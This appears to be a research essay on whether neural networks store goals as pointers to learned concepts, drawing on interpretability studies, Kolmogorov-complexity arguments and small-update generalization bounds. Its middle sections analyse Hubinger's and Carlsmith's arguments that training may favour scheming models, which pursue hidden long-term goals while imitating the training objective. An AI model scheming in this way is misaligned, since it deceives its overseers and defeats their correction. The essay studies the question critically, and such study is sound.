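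Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a similar agent in more detail and found 59 channels that store planned moves. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%. The network starts paths at both the boxes and the targets and extends them a few squares at a time. When two paths conflict, the more active one suppresses the other.

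The targets' locations therefore enter the planning process at an identifiable place, which is roughly what the pointer view predicts. But the agent also prefers short paths, because it lost 0.1 points for each step in training, and this preference doesn't enter at any such place. The channels don't encode a path's length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because its two ends meet sooner during planning. Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

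This also complicates the vocabulary bound. Someone who listed everything the planning channels represent would find boxes, targets and moves, but not the preference for short paths, because it exists only in the timing of the search. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their agent is a real mesa-optimizer. The 2019 definition requires a criterion that the network explicitly represents, and the competition between paths arguably meets that requirement, but the preference for short paths does not.

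### Goals in a language model's prompt

A language model often gets its goal from the prompt, so it has to connect words to actions as it runs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave the model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of small grids and told it to move to a goal square. They trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activity just before it began to reason. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural-network probe correctly identified the contents of 75.7% of squares, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The neural-network probe's top prediction for the goal's location was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

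On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this blurry reconstructed map. However, editing the activity where the probes had read the map, one layer at a time, didn't change the model's moves. In preliminary experiments, its moves changed only when the researchers edited every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. The model can look back at the grid's description at any point, so the probes may have been reading a copy of the goal's location that it didn't use.

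Keys distracted the model. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71.4% compared to 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That looks like one of Belrose and Pope's context-activated heuristics, in a model that otherwise pursued the stated goal quite well.

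### A direction for what the model prefers

The best evidence for something that many goals share comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, by Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026). They had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and fitted a score for each task to those choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. On topics left out of training, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.83.

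This direction also controlled the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activity on one task's words and subtracted it from the activity on the other's. The model chose the first task about 99% or 1% of the time, depending on the sign. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The direction also worked under different personas. By default, the probe scored harmful tasks well below harmless ones, but harmful tasks scored higher when the model was prompted to be evil. Across six personas, steering moved the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95%.

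In another test, prompts told the model things like "you adore cheese". The probe's scores for tasks about cheese went up, and for tasks of this kind the changes in score closely matched the changes in the model's choices. This is close to what the pointer view predicts, since a sentence connects a concept the model already has to a general evaluation, and the evaluation affects what the model does. But Gilg and colleagues edited the evaluation, not the concept of cheese, so they didn't run the edit-the-concept test.

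The result may not hold for every model. On the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted choices even better, but steering with it didn't produce a similar effect. Probes also didn't transfer between that model's default persona and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. Even in Gemma, several perpendicular directions predicted the model's preferences, not just one. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model might compress different personas' preferences into a shared space, while a larger one represents them separately. If so, the evidence for a shared part could get weaker as models grow.

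An internal "value" can also represent something other than a preference. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely the model is to succeed at its current task. They built it from conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule, by comparing activity just before and just after the model satisfies the rule. On maths problems, the model went back and corrected itself more when they pushed it towards low value and less when they pushed it towards high value. But raising the value of an option in the prompt didn't make the model choose that option more often. The direction seems to track whether the current attempt is going well, which a model could do for any goal.

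Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether positive or negative internal states affect later choices. A model read descriptions of two meaningless "zones", and while it processed one of them, the researchers added a direction associated with pleasant or unpleasant states. They then switched the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. The text was identical in every condition, yet more positive steering made models favour the steered zone more. The effect was robust in five of seven models. One exception was Gemma-3-27B, whose choices Gilg and colleagues had thoroughly controlled. The two studies used different directions, so they don't contradict each other, but an evaluation that affects choice in one set-up may not in another. In the model family whose training Berg and Kaiser traced, the effect was nearly absent at first and appeared mainly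 during training on preferences, so models probably learn the link between evaluation and choice.

### The weakest premise that pointers need

The pointer view requires only that the representation of one concept steers a network's actions across many contexts. The network doesn't need a distinct goal slot, and the weights that read the concept can be scattered and have other functions. The concept should also be useful for something besides the goal, such as prediction, because otherwise it is hard to distinguish from a standalone detector.

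None of these experiments establishes even this much. Mini and colleagues redirected an agent by editing what it represented, but only in mazes, and less reliably in some parts of them. Gilg and colleagues controlled choices between very different tasks, but by changing how much the model favoured a task. A better test would change a concept such as "honesty" in a capable model and check whether its behaviour shifts to match in conversations, programming and long projects. Experiments that use fine-tuning to select one of a model's existing concepts come closer to this test.

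The main alternative is that a goal is spread over many habits, each tied to its own context. A model that appears to value honesty might have one habit of correcting false statements about history and another of reporting failed tests when it writes code. Editing its concept of honesty might change how it talks about honesty without changing either habit. Training away one habit wouldn't affect the other, and the model would need a new habit for each new kind of situation. If most goals in capable models were like this, the pointer view would fail even in its weakest form.

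A failed edit wouldn't be enough to show that a model has no pointer to a concept, since the researchers might have missed the copy that affects its behavior. They would also need to show that the edit changed the model's other uses of the concept, such as its predictions about whether other people are being honest. If those predictions changed across many contexts but the model's own honesty didn't, that would be strong evidence against a pointer to that concept. Mixed results seem more likely. The maze agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, and a concept could similarly guide a language model in conversation but have little influence when it writes code.

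## How many bits a pointer costs

If networks store their goals as pointers, the length of those pointers and how much it varies determine how strongly a preference for short descriptions favours one goal over another. Hubinger argues that scheming models will have the goals with the shortest descriptions. Carlsmith thinks this is probably true, but that the difference in length may be tiny.

### Complexity given a world model

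The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then halts (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*). The conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. *On Empirical Entropy* (2011) gives the formal definition.

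Let W be a network's world model and G its goal, each written out as a string of bits. The chain rule relates the complexity of the pair to the complexity of its parts:

K(W,G) = K(W) + K(G|W), up to small terms.

The shortest program that prints W, followed by the shortest program that computes G from W, produces both, so the complexity of the pair can't be much more than the sum of the two programs' lengths. It also can't be much less, and the proof of this relies on there being so few short programs.

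Now take two models with the same world model and different goals, G₁ and G₂. Subtracting one total from the other gives

K(W,G₁) − K(W,G₂) ≈ K(G₁|W) − K(G₂|W).

K(W) cancels, however large it is, and the complexity of each goal on its own doesn't appear. Suppose defining honesty from scratch takes a million bits, and W contains the definition. Those million bits are part of K(W), so they count towards both totals, even if only one of the models pursues honesty. A planning procedure that both models share also cancels.

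K(G|W) has two simple upper limits. If G is one of N concepts that a program can list from W, its number on the list is enough to identify it, so K(G|W) is at most log₂N plus a constant. A program can also ignore W and describe the goal in full, so K(G|W) is at most K(G) plus a constant. The first limit will be far lower for a goal like honesty, but "move right" may take as few bits to describe in full as to pick from the list. Both limits apply to the shortest possible description, and a network might use a longer one.

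The "small terms" in the formula above can grow with the logarithm of K(W), which is about 40 bits for a trillion-bit world model. That is negligible compared to the world model, but it could be as long as the pointer. *Information Decomposition Diagrams Applied beyond Shannon Entropy* (2022) states a version that replaces W in the last term with the shortest program for W, which leaves only a constant error. This is the right version for comparing pointers.

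### The simplest goal of each kind

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compares the simplest goal that each of his three kinds of model could have. The comparison is for a world with low path dependence, where similar training runs reach much the same simple solution whatever happens along the way.

An internally aligned model has to store the whole training objective in its goal. A corrigibly aligned model needs only a pointer, but the pointer has to pick out the right thing in every situation that training includes. A scheming model can have any long-term goal, such as collecting stamps, so the length of its simplest possible goal doesn't depend on the training objective. Hubinger concludes that as the training objective gets more complex, the goals of both kinds of aligned model get longer, and the schemer's will eventually be the shortest.

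Hubinger accepts that scheming is slower, because a schemer needs a few extra steps of reasoning to get from its own goal to the training objective. But he says this reasoning takes time but no additional storage, since any capable model already has the planning ability it requires.

His conclusion is nearly true by definition for internally aligned models, since they contain the full objective. It is much less obvious for corrigibly aligned models, whose goals point to a concept such as "honesty". The length of such a goal grows with the complexity of the concept only if more complex concepts need longer pointers.

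### Carlsmith's estimates

Carlsmith first asks how many parameters (weights) a schemer could save if an honest model had to store honesty in full. GPT-4 seems to represent many concepts as complex as honesty with roughly a trillion parameters. If there are at least 10,000 such concepts and they take up at most 1% of the parameters, each uses at most a million on average. If the simplest scheming goal took a single parameter, scheming would then save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the network. The estimate is rough, because honesty may be more complex than the average of these concepts and because concepts can share parameters. But it would have to be too low by a factor of thousands for the saving to be a noticeable part of the network.

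More importantly, Carlsmith argues that a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, or it couldn't tell what its developers want. He notes that Hubinger and co-authors themselves wrote in 2023 that what matters is a goal's complexity given a good world model. That leaves only the extra complexity of making a concept the goal once the model has it. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may well take more parameters to represent, but "go for that" seems equally short for either concept.

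To limit how long a pointer needs to be, he supposes that a model has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) concepts it could pursue. Each could have its own 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If the intended goal has a pointer of average length and each bit takes one parameter, then pointing at that goal takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing at the simplest scheming goal. In a trillion-parameter model, 50 parameters are one twenty-billionth of the total.

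The assumed number of concepts is very generous, at more than a thousand for every parameter. Picking one concept from a list of 10,000 takes only 14 bits, and picking one from a list of 500,000, Carlsmith's figure for the words in an unabridged dictionary, takes 19. A goal built from several concepts would need several pointers. The less secure assumption is that the network encodes concepts efficiently and that the pointer to the intended goal is about average in length. Nothing guarantees either, and Carlsmith expects the details of the argument to be tricky.

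### Seven bits in a database of concepts

Pointers may also differ in length. Carlsmith imagines a numbered database of concepts in which lower numbers take fewer bits to write. If the intended goal is at location 12,634, "reward" is at 35,364, and some goal that would motivate scheming is among the first 100, then the scheming goal has the shortest pointer. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to argue that simplicity favors scheming, though he doesn't want to rely heavily on the database analogy.

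In binary, 12,634 has 14 digits and 100 has 7, so pointing at the intended goal takes about 7 more bits. As a share of the network's capacity, 7 parameters in a trillion are negligible. But the difference matters much more if training selects each program with a probability proportional to 2^−length, so that every extra bit halves its chances. Location 100 would then be 12,634/100, or about 126, times as likely as location 12,634. If these were the only two candidates, the intended goal would have a probability of about 0.8%.

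The table applies both measures to the comparisons so far, counting one parameter per bit.

| Comparison | Extra bits | Share of a trillion parameters | Factor under 2^−length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location 12,634 instead of 100 | 7.0 | 7 in a trillion | 126 |
| Location 35,364 instead of 100 | 8.5 | 8.5 in a trillion | 354 |
| A 50-bit pointer instead of one that is almost free | 50 | 1 in 20 billion | about 10¹⁵ |
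| Honesty stored in full instead of a one-parameter goal | 999,999 | 1 in a million | about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ |

Replacing the full concept with a pointer therefore makes the schemer's advantage much smaller on either measure, but on the second measure the remaining advantage can still be decisive.

### Which measure describes training

The explanation of simplicity bias that Carlsmith finds most compelling is that a more compact algorithm leaves parameters free, which training can use to raise the score in other ways. Seven spare parameters in a trillion could hardly make a difference, so other factors would decide between the two goals, such as which one the network happened to learn first. Discussing the AI Optimists essay, Carlsmith adds that the extra thinking a schemer has to do seems more important to him than the simplicity of its goal.

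The alternative is that training works roughly like drawing programs at random. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* defines the probability of an output as the chance that a computer fed coin flips will produce it, which is the sum of 2^−length over all the programs that produce it. A program with seven extra bits needs seven more flips to match. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to be assuming something like this, but says he won't assume it himself.

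There is some evidence that training favors simple functions. Hubinger and Carlsmith both cite work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that training reaches a given solution about as often as drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that perform well. In small networks, random weights also produce simple functions more often than complex ones. The Levin bound, a theorem that limits the probability of a function f to a constant times 2^−K(f), seems to explain this. But Carlsmith suspects that we can learn very little from the theorem. It appears to hold for any distribution over weights, because once you have the distribution, whatever is probable under it is easy to encode.

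Even if these results extend to large networks, they don't establish how much a seven-bit difference matters. They show a general tendency across functions of very different complexity, whereas the two networks here differ by seven bits in perhaps a trillion. The probability could easily fall more slowly than 2^−length. If it halved with every ten extra bits instead of every one, the factor of 126 would shrink to 1.6.

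Suppose "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal. Taken literally, a strong bias towards simple goals implies that training should produce models with that goal, even if the training was all about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this, and most stories about scheming involve goals with some connection to training. He also sees a tension in the argument, because if training keeps simplifying a model's goal, a would-be schemer can't expect its goal to survive and so has less reason to cooperate. Hubinger answers that the model might cooperate anyway, in case its goal is the one that training favours.

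Both measures ignore the order in which a network learns things. If that order matters, the number of bits in the final goal is less important than how easily training can reach it from the previous goal. In his post *Sticky goals*, Hubinger proposed training an agent to build diamond houses in one area of Minecraft, then rewarding it for collecting diamonds while keeping it out of that area, and finally letting it act freely. If it went back to building houses, this would suggest that training had kept the old goal and made collecting diamonds a means to it. One commenter offered to bet at 10:1 that the agent mostly wouldn't go back to building houses. Another expected such an agent to be too poor at planning for the experiment to show much.

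### Adding up the scheming goals

If training does follow something like 2^−length, the probability of each kind of goal is the sum over all goals of that kind, so comparing only the simplest ones isn't enough. Hubinger made this argument in a comment on the AI Optimists essay. Suppose the simplest aligned goal takes a bits, while a scheming goal takes l bits to specify that it is long-term and b more to specify what it is a goal for. Those b bits can be anything, so the probabilities of all the scheming goals add up to about 2^−l. Scheming is therefore more likely overall if l is less than a, even when a is less than l + b and the aligned goal is simpler than any particular scheming goal.

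For example, let a = 25, l = 10 and b = 20. Each scheming goal is then 32 times less likely than the aligned goal, because it is 5 bits longer. But together the scheming goals have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, compared to 2⁻²⁵ for the aligned goal, which makes them 32,768 times more likely. The calculation assumes that every way of filling in the last 20 bits gives a workable goal that leads to scheming, and that all of these goals lead to equally good performance in training. If only one in 32,768 of them met these conditions, scheming would be no more likely than the aligned goal.

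One of the essay's two writers replied that deep learning doesn't meaningfully resemble drawing random programs, and that a preference for short programs is a substantive assumption that needs evidence. Hubinger agreed that the biases of training aren't purely about simplicity, but he thinks simplicity is still a reasonable first approximation because networks tend to learn simple patterns instead of memorising their data. That tendency supports some kind of preference for simplicity, but it isn't enough to justify a specific factor like 32,768.

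### The choice of coding language

The length of a description depends on its language, but a theorem stated in *Information vs Dimension* (2024) usually makes this harmless. Replacing a computer M with a universal computer (one that can imitate any other) raises the complexity of a string by at most a constant, which is the same for every string. The constant is roughly the length of the program that lets the universal computer imitate M. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in this field prove only results that hold for every choice of universal computer.

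A constant of 100 bits doesn't matter if the strings are a billion bits long, but it is twice the length of Carlsmith's 50-bit pointer. Carlsmith says it isn't clear to him when such constants matter, but they can matter when comparing two pointers.

Müller shows how drastic the effect can be. A string of a million random bits almost certainly has no short description in a natural language, so its probability is about 2^−1,000,000. But one can alter the computer so that it prints this string whenever its input is 0 and, after a 1, runs the rest of the input as before. The computer is still universal, but the string now has a probability of at least one half. A language for goals could likewise use 0 for "honesty". "Honesty" would then take one bit, and every other goal would take one bit more than before.

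Less artificial languages can also change the result for Carlsmith's database. Addresses of different lengths need some way to mark where they end. A simple method is to write one zero for each binary digit after the first, followed by the number itself in binary. This takes 13 bits for location 100 and 27 for location 12,634, so the difference is 14 bits and the factor is 16,384 instead of 126. If every address instead takes up a fixed 16 bits, the difference is zero and neither goal has an advantage, even though the database and its order are the same.

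Müller tried to remove the arbitrariness by giving less weight to computers that are hard for others to imitate. He imagined a random walk among universal computers, where each step is one computer imitating another, and looked for the share of time the walk would spend at each. He proved that no stable shares exist for the full set of computers. He also argued that any other method would leave at least the freedom to rename the things that strings describe. Renumbering the concepts in a database is this kind of renaming.

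*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of reference computer an outstanding problem and shows that it amounts to choosing an encoding scheme. For a neural network, the natural scheme would be the way its weights determine what it does. This is partly why Carlsmith prefers to count parameters. Hubinger would similarly choose a computer whose biases match those of machine learning as closely as possible. But then we can't tell which goals are simple by thinking about them. Belrose and Pope argue that if "simple" means short in a language that gives likely things short descriptions, simple goals are likely by definition, and we can't use our intuitions about simplicity to identify them. We would have to find out by experiment, for instance by measuring how small a change to the weights can give a model a new goal.

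The objection does much less to weaken the claim that pointers are shorter than what they point at. If honesty takes a million bits to spell out and 50 to point at, the choice of language would have to change the difference by almost a million bits to make the pointer longer. Only the ranking of one pointer against another depends on small details of the code.

### Whether complex concepts are harder to point at

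Hubinger's claim that the pointer gets longer as the training objective gets more complex might still hold in the network's own code. It would hold in a database Carlsmith describes, where concepts are stored in order of complexity. "Pleasure" might take 23 parameters and be at location 15, while "wabi-sabi" takes 10,000 parameters and is at location 125,355. Writing these locations in binary takes 4 and 17 bits. So even in this database, the pointer to a concept more than 400 times as large is only 13 bits longer.

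The cost grows this slowly because a concept's position in the list depends on how many simpler concepts the model has, not on how many simpler descriptions are possible. Each extra bit in a goal's own length doubles the number of shorter strings, but hardly any of those strings will correspond to a concept in the world model. If the model has 500,000 concepts, no concept can be lower than 500,000th in the list, however complex it is.

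The order may not follow complexity anyway. An efficient code gives the shortest names to the things it names most often. If a concept accounts for a share p of all uses, its ideal name has about −log₂p bits, which is about 10 bits for one use in a thousand and 20 for one in a million. A model that developers train to be an honest assistant may use "honesty" more often than many simpler concepts. Carlsmith similarly says that "threat" seems simpler to people than "hydrogen", plausibly because threats mattered more in the environment we evolved in. He points out that if relevance to training makes a concept easier to pursue, both the intended goal and reward should benefit, since few things are more relevant to training.

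Hubinger expects complex objectives to be harder for a different reason, which is that a model, like the duckling, may settle on slightly the wrong pointer. Even "the reward" could mean the mathematical value of the reward function or the contents of certain transistors, and a model with the wrong one will eventually make mistakes. This is plausible, but it concerns how much training it takes to find a pointer, not the pointer's length. Suppose two candidates lead to different behaviour on only one task in a million. One bit is enough to record which of them the model pursues, but training will need about a million tasks to include one that distinguishes them. A complex objective probably has more close alternatives of this kind, so it could be harder to learn without taking more bits to store.

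### Concepts that the model derives as it runs

A pointer needs a concept to point to, and a very compressed model might not store that concept. This came up in the discussion of *Sticky goals*, where a commenter objected that a schemer also needs a pointer to the training objective, because it has to know what to imitate, so scheming shouldn't save any bits when the objective is complex. Hubinger replied that a schemer can build this pointer in its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while it runs, whereas a corrigibly aligned model must store it in its weights.

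The commenter suspected that deriving the objective each time would need extra machinery, which would take up weights. They also suggested that an aligned model could use the same derivation and store a pointer to its result. The two models would then differ only in whether their goal points at that result or at something arbitrary, such as stamps. Hubinger answered that the derivation needs no special machinery, only knowledge of what the developers want, which every capable model should have. But if every capable model has that knowledge, an aligned model could presumably just point at it.

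After talking to Hubinger, the commenter accepted his position in an extreme case. If training favoured only short descriptions, the world model might shrink to something like the laws of physics, and the network would work out everything else while running. It would store no concept of honesty or of its developers. A simple arbitrary goal would still produce good behaviour in training, because the model would work out that scheming was useful. An aligned goal, on this view, would have to spell out the training objective in full.

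That last step seems too strong if simplicity means Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores how long a program takes to run. Suppose a schemer can derive the training objective from its world model, its planning procedure and a short goal such as "stamps". Then the objective also has a short description, which is to run the schemer's reasoning with the goal "stamps" and read off its conclusion about what training rewards. This description is longer than "stamps" only by the instructions for running the reasoning and finding the answer in it. Those instructions could easily be longer than the pointers in Carlsmith's database, especially if the reasoning is messy and the answer never appears in one place. So the schemer's goal may well be shorter, but its advantage shouldn't keep growing as the training objective gets more complex.

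Real networks are also far from the extreme case. A language model does far too little computation per token to derive human concepts from physics whenever it needs them, and Claude 3 Sonnet evidently had a ready-made representation of something as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge. More likely, networks store the concepts they use often and derive rarer ones when they come up. A goal could then point directly at a stored concept such as "coin", but it could pick out a derived concept only by description, and someone searching or editing the stored concepts would not find the derived one.

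## What a limit on the size of an update constrains

Carlsmith's estimate that a pointer needs at most about 50 bits comes from counting concepts. Researchers have also measured how small a change to a real network's weights can be and still alter its behaviour a lot. If a few hundred bits are enough, most of what the changed model does must come from the weights it already had.

### Thirteen trained numbers

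LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to each weight matrix, the table of numbers by which a layer multiplies its input. For a model with 7 billion weights, even the smallest LoRA update contains millions of trained numbers, while TinyLoRA, a variant from February 2026, can train as few as one number.

TinyLoRA starts from a standard way of splitting a weight matrix M into pairs of directions. Each pair has an input direction, an output direction and a strength. The further the layer's input lies along the input direction, the more the layer adds along the output direction. TinyLoRA takes the two strongest pairs and changes how they feed into each other:

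M′ = M + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

V holds the two input directions, U the two output directions and Σ the strengths. Each P is a fixed, random 2-by-2 matrix. Training adjusts only the v's, and different layers can share them. If every v is zero, the result is the original model.

The TinyLoRA paper used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 model with about 7.6 billion weights on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, rewarding correct answers. Training 13 numbers of 16 bits each, a total of 208 bits or 26 bytes, brought the model to about 91% accuracy, though one passage in the results gives 94.7%. Training a single number brought it to nearly 82%.

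Without reinforcement learning, updates had to be 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. This is probably because supervised training makes a model imitate worked solutions word by word, so the update also stores details that don't affect whether the answer is right. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures this on a different task with 2,000 training examples. At equal accuracy, supervised updates stored about 193 bits specific to those examples, compared with about 57 for updates from reinforcement learning.

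### How much the update added

The TinyLoRA paper gives two baselines for the 91% result, 76% in the text and 88.2% for the 7B model in one table. The higher figure seems to belong to another model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports exactly 88.2% for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, whereas the TinyLoRA experiments started from the Instruct version, which has had further training in following instructions. So 76% is the right baseline, and the 13 numbers added about 15 points.

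However, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists a score of 91.6% for the Instruct model as released, much higher than 76%. The two tests presumably used different prompts or different rules for extracting the answer. If so, training the 13 numbers may mostly have taught the model to answer in the way the TinyLoRA test required. The TinyLoRA paper similarly proposes that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for example towards longer solutions.

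The paper also mentions that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The Llama model it tested improved much less from tiny updates. It barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers and reached 85% with about 500. It would be a mistake to treat 13 trained numbers as typical for language models.

### Few dimensions and few bits

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, reran TinyLoRA on ten models from four families and also tested a method that uses no gradients. This method tries values for the v's and counts how many problems in a random batch the model then solves. It chooses the next values using a smooth statistical model fitted to all the results so far. With up to four trained numbers, it worked at least as well as reinforcement learning. On the 7B and 8B models, when only the model's single most likely answer was scored, it overtook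 the final result of reinforcement learning after about 2,000 attempted solutions, compared with the 101,000 that reinforcement learning had used.

Kulkarni and colleagues connect the success of such small updates to the low intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning. To measure a task's intrinsic dimension, researchers train a small set of parameters, which a fixed random rule spreads over the whole network. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of parameters that reaches a set share, usually 90%, of the performance of training every weight. TinyLoRA's developers found that larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of the performance of full fine-tuning, so the intrinsic dimension seems to fall as models grow.

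Limiting the number of dimensions in an update doesn't by itself limit the number of bits, though. A single number with enough decimal places could encode an update of any length, and the 13 numbers amount to 208 bits only because the developers stored each one in 16 bits.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured bits directly, using a measure closely related to conditional description length. They define the complexity of a task given a model as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when it can use the model's weights. That length can't be computed in general, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit. Their programs were Python scripts containing compressed training examples, a compressed prompt or a LoRA update, and they counted everything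 except the software libraries.

The pretrained models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2%. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Following detailed instructions took more bits, and the best scores required slightly more than ten million.

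Such programs are short only because the model has already learned so much. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments, the smaller Olmo3 scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. The pretrained model needed a program of about five million bits to reach 67.6%. After post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits made little further difference. This may be partly because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems. TinyLoRA's 208 bits likewise exclude what earlier training had already stored in the Instruct model.

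### Counting the possible updates

Suppose a fixed procedure turns each string of b bits into an update to a fixed base model. There are 2ᵇ such strings, so at most 2ᵇ updated models. This limit doesn't depend on what the models do. One bit could switch between a model that writes limericks and a model that runs a company, provided the base model can do both. The complexity of the two behaviours is in the base model, just as the million bits needed to define honesty were in the world model in the chain rule example.

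A 208-bit update can produce at most about 4 × 10⁶² different models. This leaves plenty of room for goals, since 208 bits could hold four of Carlsmith's 50-bit pointers. The number of updates that differ in any important way is probably much smaller, since Kulkarni and colleagues' search would have worked badly if similar settings had not produced similar accuracy.

Limiting the number of bits in an update is also different from limiting the number of weights it changes. Some of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs contain a few compressed examples and, when run, fine-tune the model on them. This can change a very large number of weights, but programs of a given length can produce no more different models than there are programs of that length.

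A small update also doesn't have to bring out something the base model already does often. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model can already do. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* cites earlier work which found that it mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Zeng and colleagues found a larger effect in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They gave the original and trained versions the same number of attempts at each competition problem, up to 128, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained version's solve rate was 13 to 30 percentage points higher. They didn't limit the size of the update, so their result doesn't establish what a 208-bit update can do.

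The counting argument fits the pointer view but doesn't establish it. TinyLoRA's random matrices have no particular relation to the model's concepts, and a successful update might change the model's style without making it pursue anything new. Steering vectors are better evidence for the pointer view because a researcher can build one from a chosen concept.

### From few updates to a bound on error

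A limit on the number of updates does constrain how misleading good training performance can be. If someone chooses one update before seeing the n training problems, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, bounds the probability that its error rate is more than t higher on new problems than on the training problems. That probability is at most e^(−2nt²).

In practice, training chooses the update after seeing the problems. If there are many candidates, one of them may do well by luck, and training will tend to pick it. But there are at most 2ᵇ candidates, so the probability that any of them is misleading by more than t is at most 2ᵇ × e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small probability d and solving for t gives

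error gap ≤ √((b ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n).

This holds with probability at least 1 − d for whichever update training picks.

GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems. With b = 208 and d = 0.05, the numerator is 144.2 + 3.0 = 147.2. Dividing by 15,000 gives 0.0098, and the square root is about 0.10. If a model with a 208-bit update solves 91% of the training problems, we can be 95% confident that it would solve at least 81% of new problems from the same source.

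The table gives the bound for updates of other sizes, with the same n and d and 16 bits per number.

| Update | Bits | Possible updates, at most | Largest error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trained number | 16 | 65,536 | 0.03 |
| 13 trained numbers | 208 | 4 × 10⁶² | 0.10 |
| 500 trained numbers | 8,000 | about 10²⁴⁰⁸ | 0.61 |
| All 7.6 billion weights | 121.6 billion | about 10^(36.6 billion) | 2,370 |

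An error gap can't be larger than 1, so the bound in the last row places no limit on it. A fully fine-tuned model may still do well on new problems, but this argument can't rule out that it will do badly. The bound is below 1 only if the update takes less than about 2.9 bits per training problem. Listing the data that produced a full update might describe it more briefly, but a written maths problem takes far more than three bits, so the bound would still not fall below 1.

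### Bounds for larger updates

In July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang's *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gave the first informative bounds of this kind for reinforcement learning on a model with billions of parameters. They first trained a "teacher", Qwen3.5-4B with an ordinary LoRA update. They then gave another copy of Qwen3.5-4B, the "student", a TinyLoRA update and trained it to match the teacher's predictions for each token of the student's own answers. Finally, they rounded each of the student's 3,984 trained numbers to one of five values.

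The bound depends only on the final update and its score, so the teacher could be any size. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy with updates of only 3,426 to 7,987 bits. On 7,500 problems, updates of these sizes would still allow an error gap of 0.40 to 0.61. Zhu and colleagues therefore used about 440,000 to 2.5 million training examples in each of four areas: maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 points above the base model's and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy.

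Their proof has the same form as the derivation above, but it divides the allowed probability of failure unequally among the updates. Each update gets a share proportional to 2^−length, so shorter updates get tighter bounds. Any shares would give a valid bound, whatever training favours, if the researchers fix them beforehand and they add up to no more than one. The proof therefore doesn't rely on the contested assumption in the debate about scheming, where 2^−length described which goals training favours.

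### What has to be fixed before training

The bound holds only if the list of possible updates doesn't depend on the training problems. Zhu and colleagues therefore fixed in advance the random matrices, the layers to change and how many numbers to train. They chose the number of rounding levels afterwards, from ten options, and added four bits to every update's length to account for that choice.

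The base model also has to be independent of the training problems, which is harder to ensure. Suppose a base model had memorised the answers to all 7,500 problems during pretraining. An update of zero bits would then get a perfect training score, and the formula would give an error rate of at most 1.4% on new problems, but the model might fail most of them. Qwen's developers removed training text that overlapped heavily with test questions. This protects the test results, but it wouldn't remove GSM8K's training problems, which are the ones that matter here. So the figure of 0.10 illustrates the method and isn't a real guarantee for Qwen2.5. The same doubt applies to Zhu and colleagues' bounds if Qwen3.5's pretraining data included some of the public datasets they used.

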